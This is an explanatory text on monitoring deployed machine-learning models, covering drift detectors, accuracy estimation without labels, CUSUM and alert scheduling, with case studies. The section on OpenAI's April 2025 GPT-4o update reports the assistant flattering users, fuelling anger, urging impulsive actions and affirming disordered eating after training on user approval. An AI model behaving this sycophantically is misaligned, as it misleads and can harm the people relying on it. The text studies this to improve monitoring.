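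The detector reduced each image to 512 numbers and appended the model's 14 outputs. It then compared samples of 500 images from separate periods using a two-sample test called maximum mean discrepancy. This test transforms the numbers so that it can compare the shape of the data as well as its average, then computes a p-value by shuffling images between the samples. The detector registered the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave after a delay, while the average AUROC stayed almost level.

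Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor way to find data drift. Their result also supports the caution that a detected shift need not reduce measured performance, but it does not show that the shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the model helped or hindered doctors who were looking for it. Software had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and drift could have affected that software too. Averaging over all 14 findings could also hide changes in single ones. In further experiments, average scores moved by less than 3% while the scores for single findings moved more.

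In those experiments, the researchers changed the patient mix themselves, with 4,000 images in each sample. The detector responded when they replaced 5% of one sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 and over they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference. The detector was also less sensitive with smaller samples. When they replaced 40% of one sample with men, it responded with 4,000 images per sample but never with 500. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

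Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alert as a prompt to pay for new labels or to correct a sampling plan. The bank's stratified sample, which gave an overall error rate of 1.96%, shows why a correction may be needed. If the replacement-cards queue grows from 50,000 to 150,000 messages a day while total volume stays the same, and the error rates remain 5% in that queue and 1.8% elsewhere, the overall rate rises to 2.28%. A program that still uses the old queue sizes will keep reporting 1.96%.

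In American hospitals, staff noticed prediction drift in sepsis alerts before any detector picked it up. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the Epic Sepsis Model scores patients' risk of it. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21%). The number of patients fell by 35%, while the number of alerts rose by 43%.

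The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If every patient who would have triggered an alert had stayed and only others had left, the share would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether these were false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. It does confirm the nurses' complaint about workload, and the researchers note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. They add that hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that this response may not suit patients with COVID-19.

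*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with changes designed to be detectable but harmless. It used two public models that read chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its outputs as weighted sums of them. Some changes to the internal numbers have no effect on these sums. If an output is 2a − b, for example, adding 1 to a and 2 to b leaves it the same. The researchers made six changes of this kind. A detector that monitored the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, and one that monitored the outputs raised none.

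They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The detector on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the one on the outputs in 52%. The best predictor of harm depended on how the researchers defined harm. Shifts in the average output probability best predicted a rise in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. The internal numbers best predicted losses in AUROC, while shifts in the average output probability predicted them less well than a simple baseline. In 22 of 60 cases, altering the images improved the match between the models' probabilities and the true frequencies.

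Both models had fallen short of the quality standard that Badea and colleagues set in advance, and blurring an image with software only crudely imitates a faulty scanner. Two other models that met a standard reproduced the result for changes that don't affect the outputs. That result is stronger than the ranking of the detectors because it rests on algebra.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

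Some methods estimate the error rate directly, without waiting for outcomes. The simplest uses the model's confidence, which is the score it gives to the queue it chose. A model is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of correct answers, so that about 90% of the messages with a confidence of 0.90 are in the right queue. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy.

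Suppose the bank's model has a confidence of 0.995 for 900,000 of a day's messages and 0.845 for the other 100,000. The expected number of mistakes is 900,000 × 0.005 plus 100,000 × 0.155, which is 20,000, or 2% of all messages. The bank can calculate this the same evening. If the number of lower-confidence messages later doubles to 200,000 and the total stays the same, the estimate rises to 3.5%. A manager can convert this figure into staff hours or costs, unlike a PSI.

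The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated for the messages the bank receives now and that there is no concept drift. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) notes that such estimates are impossible without some assumption about what has changed. Like most work on the subject, the paper assumes that P(x) may change while P(y|x) stays the same.

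Calibration can fail even under that assumption. Suppose the 100,000 doubtful messages consisted of 50,000 vague typed ones, of which the model sorted 95% correctly, and 50,000 dictated ones, of which it sorted 74% correctly. The average was 84.5%, so the score of 0.845 was calibrated. The bank then adds a microphone button to its app, and dictated messages rise to 150,000. The model is as accurate as before on each kind of message, but the doubtful group now contains three dictated messages for every vague typed one, and the model sorts only about 79% of the group correctly. The true error rate is 4.55%, while the estimate from average confidence is 3.5%.

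Białek and colleagues correct for this by recalibrating the scores to the current mix. Applied to the bank, their method would work as follows:

1. Train a second model to tell whether a message comes from the reference month or from the current period.
2. Use its answers to weight the reference messages, so that kinds that have become more common count for more. Dictated messages tripled, from 5% to 15% of the total, so each gets a weight of 3. The vague typed messages get a weight of 1.
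3. Recalculate how often each score was right, using these weights and the known outcomes of the reference month. For the score of 0.845, the result is (3 × 0.74 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 4, or 0.7925.
4. Average the corrected scores over the current messages.

This gives the true rate of 4.55%. Białek and colleagues also prove that, for measures such as accuracy, the estimate's error can't exceed the average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies in the current data. Before the correction, that gap was 5.25 percentage points for a fifth of the messages and zero for the rest. The average was therefore 1.05 points, exactly the difference between 4.55% and 3.5%. The bank can't calculate this limit without current outcomes, so it can use the limit to explain the error but not to predict it.

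### How the estimate fails

Reweighting does not correct the estimated error rate for concept drift. When the bank moves home insurance to the mortgages department, the messages are the same as in the reference month, so every weight is 1. The model's confidence does not change either, so the estimated error rate stays at 2% while the true rate is about 4.9%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions, warns of this case, in which a model remains confident in predictions that have become wrong. It adds that newer methods that track gradual change still fail when the change is abrupt.

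A technical fault, such as the app update that cuts messages short, can violate the same premise. Many of the fragments look like the short, complete messages of the reference month, which the model sorted well, so the method estimates the same high accuracy for them. That estimate may be too high, because "I have a question about my card" was usually a complete message then but may now be the start of a theft report. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and aims to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together.

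Reweighting also requires examples of each kind of message in the reference data. If nobody had dictated a message in the reference month, the bank would have no outcomes for dictated messages to reweight. An estimate that is accurate across all messages can still be wrong for a rare and important group. If 5,000 of a million messages are theft reports, the model could sort half of them wrongly and add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall error rate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore calibrates each class separately, which also makes it possible to estimate sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model finds.

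Another remedy is to use a second model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimating a model's performance from its own outputs carries its biases into the estimate, and that drift amplifies them. Its method blends those outputs with the outputs of a large general-purpose model and measures how closely the original model agrees with the blend. The method improved on earlier ones in the paper's own tests. An outside model might well help identify an ambiguous fragment, but it would have no information about the bank's reorganisation of its departments.

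Białek and colleagues ran the largest of these tests with a published design. They used US census data for all 50 states and five prediction tasks, such as whether a person's income exceeds a limit. They trained five common types of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and compared estimated with actual performance in 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and models that did worse than guessing, 959 cases remained, with 36,557 blocks of 2,000 people each. Their method estimated all three performance measures more accurately than the alternatives. But census data change slowly from year to year, so the test contains little of the sudden change that worries banks. Three of the four authors also work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software.

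Two of those three, working with academic colleagues, got less clear-cut results on artificial data in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025). Simply averaging the model's confidence scores often beat more complicated estimators, and the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which both calibration and confidence-based estimates got worse under natural shifts.

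Evidence from live systems is scarcer. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation in 45 of 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, and found an evaluation in live production in only nine. They list validating proxies among six priorities for further work.

The bank's existing daily sample of 1,000 messages is a check that requires neither premise. An error rate of 4.9% would produce about 49 mistakes in the sample, and the alert, set at 35 mistakes, would almost certainly go off on the first day. This works only if the reviewers know that home insurance has moved. If they don't, they will mark the payments queue as correct, and the bank will have to wait for the closed cases.

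### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is another proxy that is available quickly. It misled OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to the company's GPT-4o model made its ChatGPT assistant sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg for a case in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations in praise of hunger and received them.

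OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

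Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on stored questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update.

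The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

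Approval can rise while advice gets worse, as an invented example shows. A hundred people describe their plans to an assistant, and 20 of the plans are bad. An honest version praises the 80 good plans and explains what is wrong with the others. It receives a thumbs-up from all 80 people with good plans and from five of the others, for a total of 85. A flattering version praises every plan and receives 98. Its score is 13 points higher, but it has encouraged 20 people with bad plans. They may find out months later, when nobody will connect the result with the rating they gave.

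OpenAI's A/B test also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, so a good score was partly a result of that training and only weak evidence that the answers were better. A drift detector on the outputs might well have registered prediction drift, because the model had changed while its users had not. But developers release a new version because they want different outputs, so that drift would not have shown whether the answers were better.

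This account of the causes comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and published no figures from the A/B test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version or how much the thumbs signal contributed. The account is more persuasive about the decision to release, because that part reflects poorly on OpenAI, which had a reason to present itself well.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the update.

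## How fast a fault can be found for a given rate of false alarms

The bank's alert goes off at 35 mistakes in the daily sample, which normally contains 20. A limit of 25 would reveal faults sooner, but chance alone produces 25 or more mistakes on about 15% of ordinary days, so the analyst would investigate a model with no fault 56 times a year.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the first correct alert. The average time between false alarms is how long, on average, a check runs on a model with no fault before it raises an alert. With the same data, changing the alert limit can't improve both. If a model makes 1,000 predictions a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the average number of daily mistakes goes from 20 to 30, but a normal day sometimes produces 30 mistakes and a faulty day sometimes produces 22. A lower limit therefore leads to alerts on more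 faulty days, but also on more normal ones.

The standard error, which measures how much a sample's error rate varies by chance, is 0.44 percentage points for 1,000 messages at a true rate of 2%. A limit two standard errors above 2% gives about eight false alarms a year and takes 1.7 days on average to detect a rise to 3%. A limit of three standard errors gives one false alarm in two years and takes 3.7 days. A limit of four gives one in 87 years and takes 13 days. To shorten the delay without more false alarms, the bank needs more data or needs to use its existing data better. If staff read 2,000 messages a day, a limit of three standard errors would detect the rise in 1.8 days, still with one false alarm in two years.

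*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off in a single simulated run, where the average of a noisy series rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the detector raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but caused a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations lasts about two months at one observation a day, or one second at 60 a second.

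### Hourly, daily and weekly checks

The bank can check its sample every hour, day or week. The normal approximation, which treats the error rate in a sample as a draw from a bell curve, gives a quick comparison of these schedules. The daily check raises an alarm when the sample's error rate exceeds 3.33%, which is three standard errors above 2%. If the true rate is 3%, the standard error is 0.54 points, so the limit is 0.61 standard errors above the true rate, and the chance of an alarm is about 0.27 each day. A weekly check covers 7,000 messages, which lowers the limit to 2.50%. A true rate of 3% is 2.4 standard errors above that limit, and the chance of an alarm is about 0.99.

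When the model has no fault, the measured value has a 0.00135 chance of exceeding three standard errors at each check. Multiplying this chance by the number of checks in a year gives the expected number of false alarms per year. The delays below assume that the fault starts just after a check.

| Check | Messages per check | False alarms a year | Average delay, rise to 3% | Average delay, jump to 10% |
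|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 42 | 12 | 2.2 days | 1.6 hours |
| Daily | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.7 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 7,000 | 0.07 | 7 days | 7 days |

The daily check finds the rise to 3% sooner than the weekly one, but it has seven times as many false alarms. If the bank raised the daily limit to 3.55 standard errors, both checks would have 0.07 false alarms a year and an average delay of about seven days. The weekly check would then have a 99% chance of finding the fault by the end of its first full week, compared with 67% for the daily check.

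The approximation is poor for the hourly check because an hour's sample contains fewer than one mistake on average, and such small counts don't follow a bell curve. The limit works out at four mistakes, and an exact calculation gives 86 false alarms a year instead of 12. Raising the limit to five reduces the number to 13, but a rise to 3% then takes about five days to find. The daily check gives fewer false alarms and finds the rise sooner. The approximation also slightly understates the daily check's false alarms. With a limit of three standard errors, which 34 mistakes would exceed, the exact figure is 0.9 a year. With the bank's own limit of 35, it is 0.5.

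For a jump to 10%, frequent checks work better, because a large fault is obvious in a small sample and waiting for a larger sample only adds delay. Even with the limit of five, the hourly check finds the fault in 2.4 hours on average. In that time the model sends about 8,000 more messages than usual to the wrong queue. Over a week, the excess would be 560,000.

### Repeated looks at growing data

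The stated false-alarm risk of an ordinary significance test, such as 5%, applies to a single test of a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. If the analyst instead keeps a running total from 1 January and tests it every morning, each test has a 5% risk. Successive totals share most of their data, but each new test still adds to the chance of at least one false alarm. For a healthy model, that chance is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and about 25% after 20. If the analyst never stops testing, a false alarm is eventually certain.

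Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit with a 10% risk of error for 1,000 random sequences with a known average. When they checked the limit only once, it was wrong in about 10% of sequences. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of them.

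Some detectors for live data have the same weakness. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that ADWIN, a popular detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window, limits the risk of a false alarm within one window but not over a whole stream, because the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

One remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the total allowed risk of a false alarm among the reviews. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does this for a fixed number of reviews and also proves a bound on the delay in detecting an abrupt change. Both results are approximate and become more accurate as each review includes more data. If the number of reviews has no limit, later reviews must get smaller shares. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at each review, which leaves the tenth about 0.0001 of a total of 0.1, and a scheme in which the shares shrink more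 slowly, which leaves it 0.0006. Both gave less sensitive tests than a method designed for continuous use, because the correction does not account for the data that successive reviews share.

### The CUSUM procedure

The daily check discards yesterday's sample, and the weekly check makes the analyst wait until the week ends. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps the evidence from earlier days and allows an alarm on any day:

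Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

Here Xₙ is the new observation, and ℓ(Xₙ) is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the fault to its probability without it. The alarm goes off when Wₙ reaches a threshold. For a rise from 2% to 3%, each mistake adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.02), or 0.405, and each correct answer subtracts 0.0103. Wₙ therefore grows on any day with more than 24.7 mistakes in 1,000 messages. Bourazas uses a simpler version in university lecture slides on quality control, with a reference value halfway between the normal and shifted levels. The bank would add each day's mistakes to the total, subtract 25, and replace any negative result with zero.

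With an alarm at a total of 12, five days might go as follows.

| Day | Mistakes | Mistakes minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | +6 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | −1 | 8 |
| 5 | 29 | +4 | 12, alarm |

No single day comes near the old limit of 35. When the model is working properly, this CUSUM raises about 0.4 false alarms a year, and it detects a rise to 3% in about three days on average. The daily limit raises 0.5 false alarms a year and takes five days. The CUSUM doesn't require the bank to read any more messages.

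Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that no procedure can do much better than CUSUM once false alarms are rare. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, he considered every procedure whose average time between false alarms is at least some chosen length. He measured each procedure's average delay in the worst case, with the least favourable starting time for the fault and the least favourable data before it. As the chosen length grows, the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the smallest possible delay approaches one. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, with the right threshold, CUSUM achieves the smallest possible delay exactly for any chosen length.

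The proofs assume that observations are independent, that their distribution changes once and abruptly, and that the engineer knows the distribution before and after the change. The result also depends on how one measures delay. Xie and colleagues note that a chart that uses only the latest observation, like the daily check, maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment of change.

Lorden's result also shows how much reducing false alarms delays detection. The smallest worst-case delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average amount of evidence that each observation contributes after the fault begins. If the rate rises to 3%, the bank's daily sample contributes about 2.2 units of evidence, so doubling the time between false alarms adds only ln(2) ÷ 2.2, or about a third of a day, to the delay. If the rate rises only to 2.5%, each daily sample contributes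 about a quarter as much evidence, and detection takes roughly four times as long.

In practice, the bank doesn't know its normal error rate exactly. If the true figure is 2.2% instead of 2%, the daily limit of 35 gives about two false alarms a year instead of 0.5. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) therefore reverses the usual problem by fixing the detection delay for a given fault and minimising the frequency of false alarms. This would suit the stolen-cards queue, where the manager knows how long a thief needs but may be unsure how many false alarms are tolerable.

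### Tests that stay valid at any time

CUSUM raises false alarms every so often for as long as it runs. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the analyst looks and whenever she stops. One such test uses an imaginary bet. The analyst starts with 1 euro and bets on each checked message that the error rate has risen from 2% to 3%. Each mistake multiplies her money by 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9898. If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9898, which is 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching 20 euros is then at most 5%. She can therefore look after every message and raise an alarm if the money reaches 20 euros, and her chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within that limit.

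If the rate is 3% from the start, she usually reaches 20 euros within two days. But if the fault begins after 100 good days, she has lost almost everything by then and needs about 89 days to recover. CUSUM tracks the logarithm of her money but never lets it fall below zero, as if the bank topped her up to one euro whenever she had less. These top-ups let CUSUM find late faults quickly, but they also mean it can't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

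Podkopaev and Ramdas use anytime-valid limits to find increases in a model's error rate while ignoring harmless drift. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the original error rate from a labelled test set, and add the largest increase the organisation will tolerate.
2. As new outcomes arrive, update a lower confidence limit for the current error rate, using a formula that remains valid at all times simultaneously.
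3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the total from step 1.

The analyst divides the permitted risk of a false alarm between the two confidence limits. If the increase in loss is within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is no more than that risk. The method works for any form of drift and any loss with a known maximum, such as one that scores each prediction as right or wrong.

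Suppose the bank's upper limit is 2.2% and it tolerates another half a percentage point, so the alarm goes off when the lower limit passes 2.7%. If the true rate is 3%, the lower limit has to come within 0.3 points of it. An ordinary limit for a single look, using half of a 5% risk, would need about 12,000 checked messages, or 12 days, to get that close, and an anytime-valid limit would need more. If the bank relied on closed cases instead of its daily sample, detection would take about 30 days longer.

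In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave the method 2,000 new cases at a time and set a tolerance of five percentage points. Confidence limits that adapt to how much the losses vary detected harmful shifts more often than limits that do not, and a limit based on betting detected them most often. They then trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on copies that were blurred, moved or scribbled over. With a tolerance of ten points, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, though it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a third experiment, a model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the method tracked how often the set missed the right label. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised this failure rate beyond the tolerance of five points.

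These experiments support the claim that the method can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, but they provide less evidence about delay in a live service, because the image tests used artificial corruptions and immediate labels. To detect faults that start late, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a 0.001 risk of a false alarm and a new test starts each day, false alarms would be at least 1,000 days apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related scheme to the same problem and finds that the average delay is shorter when the error increases more.

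Recent papers extend the idea. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses betting and controls false alarms, but its bounds on detection time hold only under certain conditions. *When Your Model Stops Working* introduces PITMonitor, which tests whether a model's probabilities still match observed outcomes. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the length of monitoring isn't fixed in advance.

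### Seasonal traffic and slow decline

The bank's calculations assume the normal error rate is the same every day. Suppose it is 1.8% on weekdays and 2.5% at weekends, which still averages 2%. The daily limit of 35 then gives more than three false alarms a year instead of 0.5, nearly all at weekends. The bank can set separate limits for weekdays and weekends. The weekly check doesn't have this problem because every sample covers all seven days of the week, though Christmas can still cause a false alarm.

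*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monthly test for loan models that ignores changes in the overall default rate. The test takes the number of defaults as given and examines only which borrowers defaulted. A recession that raised everyone's odds of default in the same proportion would not trigger it, but a model that had stopped separating safe borrowers from risky ones could. The bank would still need another check on the total number of defaults.

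The assumption of an abrupt change fails when a model declines slowly. If the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, the daily limit of 35 has an even chance of triggering an alarm by about day 53. By then, the model has made about 140,000 extra mistakes. Detection takes even longer if the reference window moves with the data. If the bank compared each day with the previous 30 days, the difference would stay near 0.16 percentage points however high the error rate rose, and the first alarm would take more than 200 days on average.

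Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar problem in conformal test martingales, which are sequential tests for any change in the data. Under gradual changes, these tests behaved much the same whether the change was harmful or harmless. Evidence of a shift could also fade as the new pattern became normal. Their method instead compares new data with a fixed starting point. In a simulation, it consistently detected a gradual harmful change. But for drifting data it tests the average error since monitoring began. After 100 days at a 2% error rate, a model would have to run for another 100 days at 3% before that average reached 2.5%.

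### Dependent data

Messages are not independent when one event prompts thousands of customers to write about the same thing. Suppose the bank's 20 daily mistakes come from about five such events, each adding four mistakes to the sample. The average is still 20, but nine events in one day are enough to pass the limit of 35. If the number of events varies randomly around five, this happens on 6.8% of days, or 25 times a year instead of once every two years.

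Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data that calculates the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. Under further technical conditions, its delay is close to the smallest possible when false alarms are very rare. To use it, the bank would need a model of how messages depend on one another, both with and without the fault. It would be simpler to set the limit from the variation in past daily counts. That restores a realistic false alarm rate but raises the limit, which lengthens the delay.

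### Hundreds of metrics at once

The bank might also track the error rate of each queue, the length of messages, the model's average confidence and many other quantities. If it checks 300 metrics a day at three standard errors, it should expect about 148 false alarms a year. If the metrics are independent, at least one will be out of range on a third of days. A Bonferroni correction brings the total back to 0.5 a year by raising each limit to 4.44 standard errors, but the average delay in detecting a rise to 3% grows from 3.7 days to 27. If the metrics are correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary. The number of metrics therefore affects both how quickly the bank finds a fault in any one of them and what share of its alerts are real.

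*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five drift detectors on census records with 14 features, over 30 simulated days with no real change. The population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records, and on almost none with 300 or more. Maximum mean discrepancy rarely raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all of the drift introduced in a separate test.

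Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same number of false alarms with and without it at every sample size. The corrected limit is also wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036, not 0.007. Testing 14 independent features at 5% each without a correction should raise an alarm on about 15 of the 30 days, but the uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, did so on fewer than one. The software may have applied a correction in both cases. The experiment is useful evidence about small samples, but it does not show how much watching many features increases false alarms.

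## Real-time monitoring or scheduled review

The bank could apply its alert limit every minute or once a month. The usual argument for checking as often as possible has three premises:

1. The harm from a fault grows until somebody finds it.
2. More frequent checks find the fault sooner.
3. People repair a fault sooner if they find it sooner.

If all three premises are true, every gap between checks allows more harm, and the bank should check its model continuously. The argument works well for some faults, but for others at least one premise is false and extra checks achieve little.

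### The parts of a delay

The time from the start of a fault to its repair has five parts:

total delay = waiting for evidence + waiting for the next check + triage + decision + repair

Evidence has arrived once the records contain something a check could detect. Triage lasts until the analyst establishes whether the alert is real. Someone with the authority to decide then chooses a response, and repair lasts until that response takes effect.

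Checking more often shortens only the wait between a fault becoming visible and the next check. If faults are equally likely to become visible at any time, that wait averages half the interval between checks, so moving from weekly to hourly checks cuts it from 3.5 days to half an hour.

Consider two faults that each send 30,000 messages a day to the wrong department. In the first, home insurance has moved to the mortgages department unannounced, and the mistakes show up only when cases close after 30 days. In the second, an app update deletes the messages' text, which a check for blank text can detect from the first message. Suppose triage, decision and repair take 12 hours in total for either fault.

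| | Moved department, weekly check | Moved department, hourly check | Blank text, weekly check | Blank text, hourly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for evidence | 30 days | 30 days | None | None |
| Waiting for the next check | 3.5 days | 0.5 hours | 3.5 days | 0.5 hours |
| Triage, decision and repair | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Total delay | 34 days | 30.5 days | 4 days | 12.5 hours |
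| Messages in the wrong place | 1,020,000 | 916,000 | 120,000 | 16,000 |

Hourly checks reduce the delay by 87% for the blank text but by only 10% for the moved department, although they prevent about 104,000 mistakes in each case. For the moved department, the bank could prevent far more mistakes by getting evidence earlier. If it told its reviewers about the move, the daily sample would show the problem after about one day instead of 30, which would prevent about 870,000 mistakes.

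### When harm stops growing

A misplaced mortgage question does about as much harm one day as the next, so the total harm from such mistakes grows steadily. By contrast, suppose a thief with a stolen card spends 500 euros an hour, starting when the customer's theft report arrives, until the card reaches its limit of 1,000 euros. The bank has a check that recognises theft reports in the wrong queue, and staff block the card 15 minutes after the check finds one.

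With a weekly check, the average loss per card is 995 euros, because the thief has nearly always finished by then. A daily check reduces the loss by only 27 euros, to 968, while an hourly check reduces it by a further 593, to 375. Checking each message as it arrives would reduce it to 125 euros.

Other harm begins only on a known date. If a bank uses a model at the start of each month to choose customers for a letter that goes out on the last day, it can correct a fault at any time before printing without loss. One careful review before printing is therefore as useful as hourly checks throughout the month.

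### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Checking more often does not help if the checks cannot detect the fault. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, and the company's checks missed them.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. New deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two faults. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted (InfoQ, 2025).

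One of the later faults was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It caused errors as the models generated text, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other fault was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

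Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model by hand, and gave it to a small group of users first. Anthropic says these tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

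Noise can hide a real drop in a model's test score. In an invented example, a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a test would need about 560,000 questions for that drop to equal three standard errors. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is still only about 2.5 standard errors on a test of 1,000 questions. Running the smaller test every hour would produce many more results, but a team that looked at them one at a time would learn little.

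A different signal might have revealed the problem from a single request. If the log recorded the length of each input and the type of server that handled it, a rule could flag any short request on a server meant for long ones. A program can also look for Thai characters in an answer to an English question without judging the answer's quality. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also said it would develop more sensitive quality tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve its users, a plan that supports real-time monitoring only in combination with better tests.

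*Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, reported on 12 September that engineers had identified the causes and put a remedy in place for each. The first fault had begun 38 days earlier.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three separate changes that affected the company's coding assistant and two related products. The servers that run the models were unaffected, so no test of those servers would have detected the problem, however often it ran.

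### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it received early warnings of a problem but did not fix it. Its software used no machine learning, but it acted automatically and faster than people could follow. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

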